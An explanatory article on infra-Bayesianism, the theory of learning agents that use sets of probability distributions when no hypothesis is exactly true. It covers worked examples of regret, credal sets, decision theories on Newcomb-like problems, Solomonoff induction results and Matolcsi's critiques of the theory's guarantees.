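# Infra-Bayesianism, non-realizability and Newcomb-like problems

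## Learning agents, sets of probabilities and the decision theories compared

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematical side of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), have developed it since 2020. They started from imprecise probability, which decision theory and mathematical economics already used and which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They generalised this idea and applied it to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results.

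Kosoy and Appel make two claims for infra-Bayesianism. The first is that an agent can have provable performance guarantees even though it gives the true world probability zero. The second is about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone predicts what the agent will do and arranges the situation accordingly. They claim that in most repeated problems of this kind, the same agent converges to the payoff that functional decision theory, a rival to the standard philosophical accounts of rational choice, would obtain. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy called success with predictors a special case of success with false hypotheses. An agent cannot fully model a predictor that fully models the agent, because each model would have to contain the other, so the agent cannot exactly describe a world that contains such a predictor.

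The theory appeared in a series of posts in August 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of joint work in which Vanessa Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, worked out the proof sketches and wrote everything up. The two later formed the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and Kosoy sought a third researcher for it in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. A note at the top of the 2020 introduction now says that its notation is obsolete and directs newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence that Brittany Gelb began publishing in May 2025. Gelb measures outcomes by losses, so lower numbers are better, while the 2020 posts use rewards.

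### Environments, policies and regret

A reinforcement learner alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and a history is the record of both up to a given moment. An environment is a rule that takes a history and the agent's next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. An environment and a policy together determine a probability distribution over histories. A loss function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and a policy's expected loss is the average loss under that distribution.

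For an agent with no fixed end date, the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses in each round. Round *t*, counting from zero, has weight (1 − γ)γ^t, where the discount γ is a number below 1. The weights add up to 1, and the closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) explains these notions with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. Two levers are enough to show how learning works. Suppose the right lever yields seeds half the time. The left lever yields them with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.3 in environment B, and the bird does not know which environment it is in. The loss is 1 for a round without seeds and 0 for a round with seeds. The bird starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, in this case one half to each environment. The left lever then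 has an expected loss of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.4, against 0.5 for the right lever, so the bird steps on the left.

No seeds come. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior probability by the probability that environment gave the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. The product is 0.05 for A and 0.35 for B, so the new probabilities are 1/8 and 7/8. The expected loss of the left lever rises to 0.625. A bird that cares only about the next round now switches to the right lever and never switches back, because the right lever behaves the same way in both environments and so provides no further evidence.

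An agent's regret in an environment is the expected loss of its policy minus the expected loss of the best policy for that environment. In A, the best policy always steps on the left lever and loses 0.1 a round. The bird that has settled on the right lever loses 0.5, so its regret is 0.4 a round. A single unlucky first step, which happens one time in ten, is enough to make it settle there.

A more patient bird would try the left lever *n* times before it settled. The first *n* rounds have a combined weight of 1 − γ^n. With γ = 0.9999, a hundred trials take up about one per cent of the total weight and leave the bird almost no chance of mistaking a rate of 0.9 for one of 0.3. As γ approaches 1, the bird can run more trials while using a smaller share of the total weight, and its regret goes to zero in both environments. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies,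 one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every member of the class as γ approaches 1. Gelb also states that if a countable class is learnable, then an agent learns it by minimising expected loss under any prior that gives every member nonzero probability.

Some classes are not learnable by any agent because they contain traps, which are irreversible mistakes. Suppose the left door leads to permanent bliss and the right door to permanent misery in one environment, and the doors are swapped in another. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by choosing a door, and that choice may leave it in permanent misery.

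The bird's calculation also assumed that either A or B was true. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls a setting realizable when the prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true environment a non-zero probability. A classical theorem on the merging of opinions then guarantees that the agent's predictions of what will happen under the policy it follows come to match the true probabilities. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong, like the settled bird's beliefs about the left lever. If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, the setting is non-realizable. The theorem then no longer applies, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability, since Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it and zero times anything is zero. An agent in the open world is normally in this position, because the world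 includes the agent itself and other things at least as complex.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which nobody can justify a probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. An observer who learns that at most 25 of them are red knows that the chance of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25, but has no grounds for preferring any value in that range. This differs from holding a probability with low confidence, because the observer has no single probability to be unsure about.

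Infra-Bayesianism represents such a state by a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so that a worst member exists. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members, since someone who considers two distributions possible should also consider it possible that a coin flip decides between them. Convexity doesn't affect the resulting choices, because the expected loss under a mixture lies between the expected losses under the distributions being mixed, so a mixture is never worse than the worst of them.

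On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an interval of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of some event E lies in this interval, and it has three options. It can bet on E and lose 1 if E doesn't happen, bet against E and lose 1 if E happens, or decline to bet and lose 0.42 either way.

| Choice | Expected loss if E has probability 0.3 | Expected loss if E has probability 0.45 | Worst case |
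|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Bet against E | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Decline | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The infra-Bayesian decision rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is declining. Diffractor and Vanessa describe the worst case using "Murphy", an imagined opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the allowed distribution that is worst for the agent. Murphy picks a distribution that gives E probability 0.3 if the agent bets on E, and one that gives it 0.45 if the agent bets against E, so the rule is not equivalent to believing any single pessimistic distribution.

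A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would treat the probability as 0.375 and bet against E, for an expected loss of 0.375. Kosoy argued in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that any average over the set leads back to the Bayesian setting, and so to the difficulties that the set was meant to avoid. An agent that averages relies on a single figure, and if E in fact has probability 0.45, its expected loss is 0.45 rather than the 0.375 it calculated. If E has probability 0.3, the agent that declines the bet loses 0.12 more on average than it would have lost by betting against E, but its expected loss is at most 0.42 across the whole interval.

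An agent that acts over many rounds needs sets of distributions over whole histories, and which histories are likely depends on how the agent behaves. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is therefore a law: a function Λ that takes a policy π and returns a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. One way to obtain a law is to start from a set of environments, let each of them interact with the policy, and collect the resulting distributions along with their mixtures. For a loss function L, the decision rule is then to choose the policy π that achieves

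min over π of [ max over μ in Λ(π) of E_μ[L] ],

where E_μ[L] is the expected loss under the distribution μ.

Diffractor and Vanessa preferred functions of this kind to plain sets of environments because different sets can be equivalent for every decision. For example, a set might contain two environments, one in which the agent always observes 0 and one in which it always observes 1. A third environment could be added in which the agent observes 0 after pressing button 0 and 1 after pressing button 1. Whichever button a policy selects, the third environment produces a history that one of the original two would also have produced. Adding it therefore cannot affect any decision, and the larger set is identical to the smaller one as a law.

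Policies in this framework are deterministic. An agent that wants to randomise must use a random-number generator in the environment, which may be biased or readable by an opponent. This matters when the agent faces a predictor, because the theory does not give the agent a private source of randomness.

Laws are attractive mainly because they can be partial. In Diffractor and Vanessa's example, a world produces a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability one, whatever it implies about the remaining bits, which may follow a rule too complex for any computer. An agent can hold and test this law without being able to describe the whole sequence, and the law may be true even when every complete description the agent could consider is false.

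### A prior over laws

Planning for the worst need not stop an infra-Bayesian agent from acting, because the agent assumes the worst only about matters on which its laws set no limits. An agent with a single law that permitted everything would never do anything, since any action might, for all it could prove, end in disaster. But an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many laws, just as a Bayesian has a prior over many environments, and Murphy can choose the worst case only within each law. Some of these laws put tight limits on disaster. One might cap the probability that the agent's owner has a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent whose experience supports that law will plan accordingly.

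The bet on E illustrates this effect. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.8 to a law on which E has a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and weight 0.2 to a law on which E may have any probability. The worst-case expected loss from betting against E is 0.2 under the first law and 1 under the second. The average weighted by the prior is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The loss from declining is still 0.42, so the agent bets. An agent that took the worst case over both laws without weighting them would decline, because its worst-case expected loss from betting would be 1.

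Kosoy explained on AXRP that the laws and the prior can also be merged into a single credal set, which contains every prior-weighted average of one distribution from each law. In the example this gives E a probability between 0.08 and 0.36, and the worst case for the bet is again 0.36. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the same distinction as two operations in a working program. A "classical mixture" combines sets of hypotheses by prior weights, while a "Knightian mixture" pools them without weights and takes the worst case over the pool. If every set has a single member and all the mixtures are classical, the agent behaves as an ordinary Bayesian.

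The regret of a policy under a law is now its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy attains under that law. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, declining has zero regret, betting against E has a regret of 0.03, and betting on E has a regret of 0.28. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regret that goes to zero on every law in the class as γ approaches 1. Gelb's result about priors also holds here, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule will learn a countable learnable class if its prior over the class gives every law nonzero probability.

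This makes the first of Kosoy and Appel's claims precise. A law is true if the real environment is among those it allows. The agent's expected loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss under a true law, and once the regret has vanished, no policy has a lower worst-case loss under that law. This holds for every true law in the class at once, so the agent ends up doing at least as well as the best guarantee that any of them supports. It may still do worse than an agent that knew the real environment, and how much worse depends on how tightly the true laws restrict the possible environments. The guarantee is very weak if they allow nearly every environment.

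### Four theories of choice

Decision theories differ on what an agent should assume when it considers what would happen if it took a given action. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare them on a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its psychological twin, who both know that they reason in exactly the same way. In separate rooms, each must choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

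Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best results. The agent's choice does not causally affect the twin, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. So a CDT agent defects, and two such agents get $1,000 each.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected results given that it performs the act, whether or not the act causes those results. Cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so an EDT agent cooperates. The same reasoning leads to bad choices when a correlation has some other source. If a hidden lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, an EDT agent who enjoys smoking would still abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

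Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in more than one place. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best results, given that every other copy of the function will produce the same output and every accurate prediction will match it. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with the twin. It also smokes in the lesion case, since a lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision.

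In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses the policy with the best expected results, judged before any observation, and follows it even when a later observation makes another act look better. Kosoy uses the names UDT and FDT more or less interchangeably. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also selects policies rather than single acts, so the two theories agree on the problems that matter for infra-Bayesianism.

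*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) defines this standard mathematically. A Newcomb-like problem consists of a loss function and a second function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Unlike an ordinary environment, the second function takes the whole policy as an input, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Each policy's expected loss is computed on the assumption that the predictor has foreseen that policy, and a policy is FDT-optimal if no other has a lower expected loss. In the twin's dilemma, the twin acts as a perfect predictor. If the loss is the shortfall from $1,001,000, cooperating has a loss of $1,000 and defecting has a loss of $1,000,000. No policy leads to the outcome in which the agent defects and the twin cooperates, so that outcome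 is not part of the comparison.

FDT's status as the standard is disputed. Kosoy measures other theories against it but doubts that its "what if" questions have a well-defined meaning in general. Kosoy objects to CDT and EDT because they start from an agent that already knows how its situation works, whereas a real agent has to find out. The infra-Bayesian results therefore concern repeated problems, in which the agent faces the same predictor round after round. The laws leave the predictor's guesses open and use "contributions", which are distributions whose total probability may be less than one. Kosoy and Appel claim that such an agent's average loss per round approaches the FDT-optimal loss as the rounds accumulate.

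## An agent whose every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism because reinforcement learning theory had few guarantees for an agent whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. Such guarantees already existed for classification and forecasting. They usually ensure that a learner does nearly as well as its best available hypothesis, even when that hypothesis is false. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which outlines a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, says the corresponding theory is much less developed for agents that take actions.

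Even for a Bayesian who only observes, the best result that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy found in the literature was Shalizi's, which requires the environment to be ergodic. This roughly means that the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objected on AXRP that the physical world settles completely only at thermodynamic equilibrium, when nothing interesting happens any more. Kosoy's earlier work on "incomplete models" had used convex sets of distributions to forecast sequences that no hypothesis fully describes.

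### Why the true world is missing

An agent with an exact model of its whole world would also have an exact model of itself, because it is part of that world. It could run the model, find out which action it was about to take, and take a different one, making the model wrong. So an agent that can consult its model and act on the result cannot have an exact model of a world that contains it. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this limit irreflexivity.

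More computing power does not remove the limit. Scott Aaronson's essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes the related point that for any machine that forecasts bits, there is a completely determined sequence it fails to predict, such as the one in which every bit is the value the machine considered less likely. A stronger machine can predict that sequence but fails on another, and so on without end.

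A second argument for irreflexivity is based on computational limits. An agent has to calculate with each of its hypotheses, so none can require more computation than the agent can perform. An exact simulation of the world would require more, because the world contains the agent and everything else. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian forecaster, has the same problem despite its unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate its observations, with more weight on shorter programs. No program can compute Solomonoff forecasts exactly, so a world that contained a second Solomonoff forecaster would not be among its hypotheses.

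Irreflexivity therefore affects any agent that reasons about modifying itself, about the hardware it runs on, or about other agents as complex as itself. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All of their hypotheses can be computed with few resources, so they give probability one to the false claim that the world can be too.

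A reader of Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate any of them. In the reader's example, the agent has to identify an unknown function that is one of two possibilities. Both take a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. One gives the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both are very hard to compute for large graphs in general. But the agent can ask for the function's value on a graph of *n* points in which every pair is joined. The value is *n* if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets, so one question identifies the function. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses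 and not on how hard it is to compute any single member.

Kosoy accepted the example but considered it mostly irrelevant, replying that it is rare for a class to be feasible to learn yet contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Escaping non-realizability in practice would require a class that people could actually specify, that is feasible to learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Kosoy thought it extremely implausible that any class met all three conditions, but did not prove it. The example is also of limited use to an agent, because a learner that has identified the clique function still cannot predict its value for most large graphs, and an agent needs such predictions to plan.

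### When a false hypothesis is good enough, and when it is not

A false hypothesis can still be useful. Suppose a Bayesian assumes that coin flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. After *h* heads in *n* flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the forecast approaches 1/2. This misses the pattern, but it is the best approximation possible with a fixed bias.

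Gelb also considers flips that come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The table gives the forecast at the end of each run.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability that the next flip is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 6/9 = 2/3 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 |
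| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 22/33 = 2/3 |

At the end of every run, the Bayesian gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to disappear. The forecast then favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of the new run, and since each run is twice as long as the last, the periods of error get longer. More data does not help, because the proportion of heads never settles, while every hypothesis the Bayesian has implies that it will. Someone who guessed that each flip would match the previous one would make about twenty mistakes in the first million flips.

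A Bayesian with a larger class of hypotheses could easily include these doubling runs, since a short program generates them. But *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) shows that doing well on a large class does not guarantee that a policy will do reasonably well outside it.

In a simplified version of Matolcsi's example, an agent has a green button and a red button. In each round it presses one and then observes a 0 or a 1. Pressing red adds a loss of 0.25, and observing a 1 adds a loss of 0.75. The buttons don't affect the observations, so green is always the better choice. Suppose that under each of the agent's hypotheses, the observations are flips of a coin with some fixed bias. Now consider a policy with what Matolcsi calls a failure mode. The agent presses red as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on,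 and presses green forever after the first departure from it.

This policy has very low regret on every hypothesis. If the coin is fair, the pattern continues in each further round with probability one half, so the expected number of red presses is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the expected loss over the agent's whole life is 0.5. Other biases give similar figures, and the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But if the environment really does alternate between 0 and 1, the agent presses red forever and loses an extra 0.25 in every round. Adding a little random noise to the alternation may not prevent this, because a policy can keep pressing red despite occasional departures from the pattern and still have low regret on every hypothesis.

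If the alternating sequence is added to the hypotheses, the same problem arises with other sequences. Suppose the agent's hypotheses include every environment that a machine with finitely many hidden states could produce and in which every mistake is reversible. A policy can still fail on the sequence with a 1 at each square-free position and a 0 at every other. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.) Under every one of the agent's hypotheses, a long stretch of this sequence is extremely unlikely, so pressing red throughout that stretch adds almost nothing to the regret.

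Matolcsi concedes that these policies look contrived and that ordinary training might never produce one. They still show that low regret inside a class does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. The risk comes from sequences like the square-free numbers, which follow a simple rule and could well occur in the world, but which look like an incredible coincidence under every hypothesis the agent has. Failure on a random-looking string would hardly matter, because the agent would almost never encounter that string.

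One response is to require the policy with the lowest expected loss under the agent's prior, rather than accept any policy with low regret. Matolcsi shows that this helps in a simple case. Suppose the agent knows that its buttons do not affect the observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite string of observations positive probability. The best policy then never presses red, because switching any red press to green would lower the expected loss.

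The argument fails if the agent also considers hypotheses on which its buttons do matter. Suppose the observations spell out a message in Morse code: the agent's actions have had no effect so far, but if it presses red until a certain round, a long run of 0s will follow. The agent complies, but the reward does not come, and a new message follows with an apology for the lie and another promise. If the prior gives fairly high weight to hypotheses on which such promises are true, and very little to any other explanation of the Morse code, the agent will keep complying. It gives up only when so much of its effective lifetime has passed that the promised reward no longer justifies complying. By then it has wasted a fixed fraction of that lifetime, so its regret does not vanish. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, since each promised reward lasts for a limited time. The class of hypotheses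 is learnable, but it does not include the environment in which the promises keep turning out to be false.

### What Solomonoff induction learns

The Morse-code agent has a peculiar prior, and a Bayesian could reply that an agent with a sensible prior would not be so easily deceived. The best evidence for this reply concerns Solomonoff induction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything. If no program can generate the odd bits, then no program generates the sequence, and Solomonoff's standard convergence theorem does not apply, even though a child would soon learn to predict the even bits.

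Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff induction learns to predict them too. More generally, suppose some computable rule predicts the bit at infinitely many positions in a sequence, abstains at the others, and is never wrong when it predicts. The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit at those positions then approaches 1. Matolcsi had thought that it might be defeated by odd bits that repeatedly encode, in Morse code, a false warning of an exception at some later even position. The theorem shows that such warnings cannot mislead it forever.

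The result holds only for a "normalised" version of Solomonoff induction. In the original version, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one, because the forecaster reserves some probability for programs that stop producing output. The normalised version rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence with repeated bits on which the original version's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1, although it always stays above some positive constant. They found this surprising, since the choice of version had made no difference to earlier results about prediction.

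They left open what happens when the regularity is itself random, as when each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7 whatever the odd bits do. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answered the question for a modified forecaster, but not for the ordinary one. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Kusum's forecaster and all its hypotheses use such an oracle.

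Kusum's theorem covers partial models that give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the next bit, like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism. The bounds may change with the history, and they can run from 0 to 1 wherever the model has no prediction to make. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast at step *t* and the interval that the model allows. If the true distribution always respects the bounds, then

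2 E[ Σ d_t² ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds and C is a constant. The total error is finite, so the forecasts converge to the allowed intervals with probability one. If K + C were 100, for example, the forecast would be outside the interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 occasions on average, out of infinitely many.

To prove this, Kusum constructs a hybrid hypothesis from the partial model and the forecaster. The hybrid copies the forecast when it lies within the allowed interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest endpoint. Because of access to the oracle, this hybrid is among the hypotheses the forecaster already considers. A Bayesian mixture can fall behind any of its members by at most a fixed amount that depends on that member's prior weight, so the forecaster cannot keep making errors that the hybrid corrects.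 The argument does not work for the ordinary Solomonoff forecaster, because no program among its hypotheses can compute its forecasts.

A Bayesian can therefore learn a partial regularity in a world that none of its hypotheses describes, which weakens any claim that this ability requires credal sets. But these theorems are about forecasters that nobody could build, and about predicting bits rather than choosing actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists simplicity priors as a rival approach to non-realizability. Its open directions include extending the 2011 result to reinforcement learning and to versions of the Solomonoff prior with limited computing resources. Another rival it lists, agnostic reinforcement learning, allows an agent some regret in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy notes that the best policy under a prior does not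 seem to satisfy such a bound automatically, but that infra-Bayesian laws can express the same requirement and the best policy under a prior over those laws does satisfy it.

### Omega's bets

Gelb uses a betting game to show how a Bayesian can act badly even with sensible beliefs about the facts. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. In each round, an agent called Omega picks one question, and its opponent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect bet loses $1. Omega is very good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

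Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't affect the correct answer. Whatever he believes about how Omega chooses the question, once he hears it he must assign a probability of at least one half to one of the two answers. Betting on that answer has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so Bob always bets.

Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and asks one that he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only when he would answer both correctly, which has a probability of one quarter. His expected loss is therefore 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475). Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look favourable one by one but lose money overall.

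Experience doesn't help Bob as long as all of his hypotheses include the causal assumption that the correct answer is independent of his bet. If he notices that yes has been a bad answer to question A, he will switch to no. Omega foresees the switch and asks question A when the answer is yes. Under each of Bob's hypotheses, one answer still has a probability of at least one half, so he keeps betting.

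He could drop the assumption and also consider the hypothesis that placing a bet tends to make the bet wrong. This hypothesis would fit his record of losses well, and he would learn to decline bets. But he would then believe that his bets change facts that may have been settled long ago. In Gelb's example, the Bayesian can therefore avoid losing money, but only by accepting a strange causal story.

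Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is a credal set that contains every distribution in which the answers are independent and evenly split, whatever rule Omega uses to choose the question. Suppose she plans to bet yes on both. The set contains this distribution:

| Probability | Answer to A | Answer to B | Omega asks | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | yes | A | wins $1.10 |
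| 1/4 | yes | no | B | loses $1 |
| 1/4 | no | yes | A | loses $1 |
| 1/4 | no | no | B | loses $1 |

Ingrid's worst-case expected loss from this plan is $0.475. Every other plan to bet on both questions has an equally bad distribution in the set. Betting on only one question doesn't help, since Omega could ask that question exactly when she would be wrong, for an expected loss of $0.50. Declining loses nothing under any distribution in the set, so she declines. She needs no theory of how Omega chooses, and she keeps the ordinary assumption that bets do not change facts.

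Ingrid would also decline if Omega were honest and picked the question by tossing a coin, giving up an expected gain of five cents a round. She can recover that gain if her prior includes a second law, under which Omega picks the question at random, and if the two laws belong to a learnable class. This is because both laws would be true of an honest Omega, and the second is narrower and supports a better guarantee.

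### How a partial law restores a guarantee

Giving an infra-Bayesian agent sets of distributions is not enough to remove its failure modes. Suppose the agent with the green and red buttons has laws that only restrict the coin's bias to some interval. Matolcsi shows that pressing red during 0, 1, 0, 1 can still have low regret on all of these laws. If a law caps the probability of a 1 below one, Murphy cannot keep the pattern going for long. If a law permits a probability of one, Murphy can do more harm by showing a 1 in every round. The agent then loses 0.75 a round, compared with 0.625 under the alternating pattern (0.375 from the observations and 0.25 from pressing red).

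The square-free sequence obeys a law that is much simpler than the sequence itself. Every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, because every multiple of 4 or 9 has a square factor. A machine with a few hidden states can keep track of this law. The law leaves all the other bits open, so it describes the sequence only partly. For example, it allows a 1 at position 25, where the sequence has a 0.

The law still rules out the failure mode. About 60.8 per cent of whole numbers are square-free, and two thirds are divisible by neither 4 nor 9. The table compares the outcomes Murphy can achieve when playing against an agent that presses red whenever the observations so far match the square-free sequence.

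| Law | What Murphy shows | Loss from observations | Loss from pressing red | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | A 1 in every round | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| No restrictions | The square-free sequence | 0.456 | 0.25 | 0.706 |
| Every fourth and ninth bit is 0 | A 1 wherever the law allows | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Every fourth and ninth bit is 0 | The square-free sequence | 0.456 | 0.25 | 0.706 |

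If there are no restrictions, Murphy does best by showing only 1s, and the failure mode does not increase the agent's worst-case loss. Under the law about fourth and ninth bits, Murphy does better by producing the square-free sequence, which makes the agent press red. An agent that always pressed green would lose at most 0.50 a round under that law, so the policy with the failure mode has a regret of about 0.21. An agent with low regret on this law therefore cannot have this failure mode, even though none of its laws describes the square-free sequence completely.

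With these losses, even a loosely fitting law exposes the failure, as long as fewer than a third of the rounds are ones in which it would allow a 1 but the environment shows a 0. According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of laws small enough for an agent to handle might still come close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet.

### Where the guarantees stay weak

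The agent loses this protection when things go much better for it than any of its laws can explain. In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. On a rainy day when it has stubbed its toe, everything fits the assumption that Murphy controls whatever the laws leave open, and the agent stays away from the stove. Then the rain stops, and it finds a coin in its pocket. A little good luck could be a trick by Murphy to get it to touch the stove. But if the sunshine and the coin are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, the trick would leave it better off overall, so Murphy would not have played it. The agent is then in a situation that cannot be the worst case under any of its laws, and a low-regret policy may do anything there, including touch the stove.

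Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, since an agent with a law that explained most of its good luck would treat the small remainder as a possible trick and stay away from the stove. But it is difficult to find laws that explain enough. One suggestion was to add laws that cap the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove, but such a law must specify the period it averages over. An environment whose good and bad stretches keep getting longer, like the doubling runs of coin flips, eventually violates every cap on the average over a fixed number of rounds.

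A law that caps the average over the agent's whole life would have to refer to the discount γ, which sets the effective length of that life, and a class of such laws may not be learnable. Matolcsi imagines a law under which the stove burns the agent a certain number of times and then starts turning things to gold, where the number grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime. The agent could test this law only by touching hot stoves for half its life. If the number were fixed, a sufficiently patient agent would lose little by testing it.

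The Morse-code problem also affects infra-Bayesian agents. An infra-Bayesian's prior can favour laws that require Murphy to announce rewards in Morse code and then deliver them. When the messages appear, the agent reasons that an unrestricted Murphy would have shown it only 1s, so Murphy must be obliged to send messages and keep promises. It therefore presses red, as the Bayesian did. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi points out that a simplicity prior might equally protect the Bayesian. Overall, Matolcsi considers the guarantees proved so far for general environments "pretty weak", though still an improvement on classical theory, and doubts that anyone will find a class of laws both detailed enough and small enough to fit inside a realistic agent.

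Kosoy was more optimistic about this in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Simple deep-learning algorithms already work across many domains, and Kosoy took this as evidence that a rich but manageable prior exists and that there is a mathematical reason for it.

Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove again to explore, which it must do to learn. Early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish to onlookers, but they led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story had finished exploring and had been burned many times, and that a change in the weather should not cancel what it had learned. Kosoy then agreed that low regret alone does not keep the agent away from the stove, but argued that natural learning algorithms would behave better than the guarantee requires. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits its experience and follows a policy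 that is good under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

Kosoy tried to turn this into a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, but ran into difficulties. In the test case, observation *q* carries a loss of 1 and action *b* a loss of 0.1, while observation *p* and action *a* carry none. The agent knows nothing about how its actions affect what it sees. Always taking *a* is optimal in the worst case. Taking *b* only in the round after seeing *p* is also optimal, because Murphy would have to show *p* instead of *q*, giving up a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 0.1.

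Kosoy proposed requiring that a policy remain optimal when a little noise disturbs the environment. With noise, *p* sometimes appears by accident, and always taking *a* becomes the only optimal policy under complete ignorance. But complete ignorance is also compatible with more specific laws, including one under which taking *b* causes *p* to appear, and the wasteful-looking policy also passes the test under some of these laws. A law that ruled out any influence of actions on observations would settle the matter in favour of *a*. Kosoy was unsure whether the requirement would be consistent for such a law unless the agent could randomise without Murphy being able to observe it. That kind of randomness would leave the theory unable to handle at least some problems with predictors.

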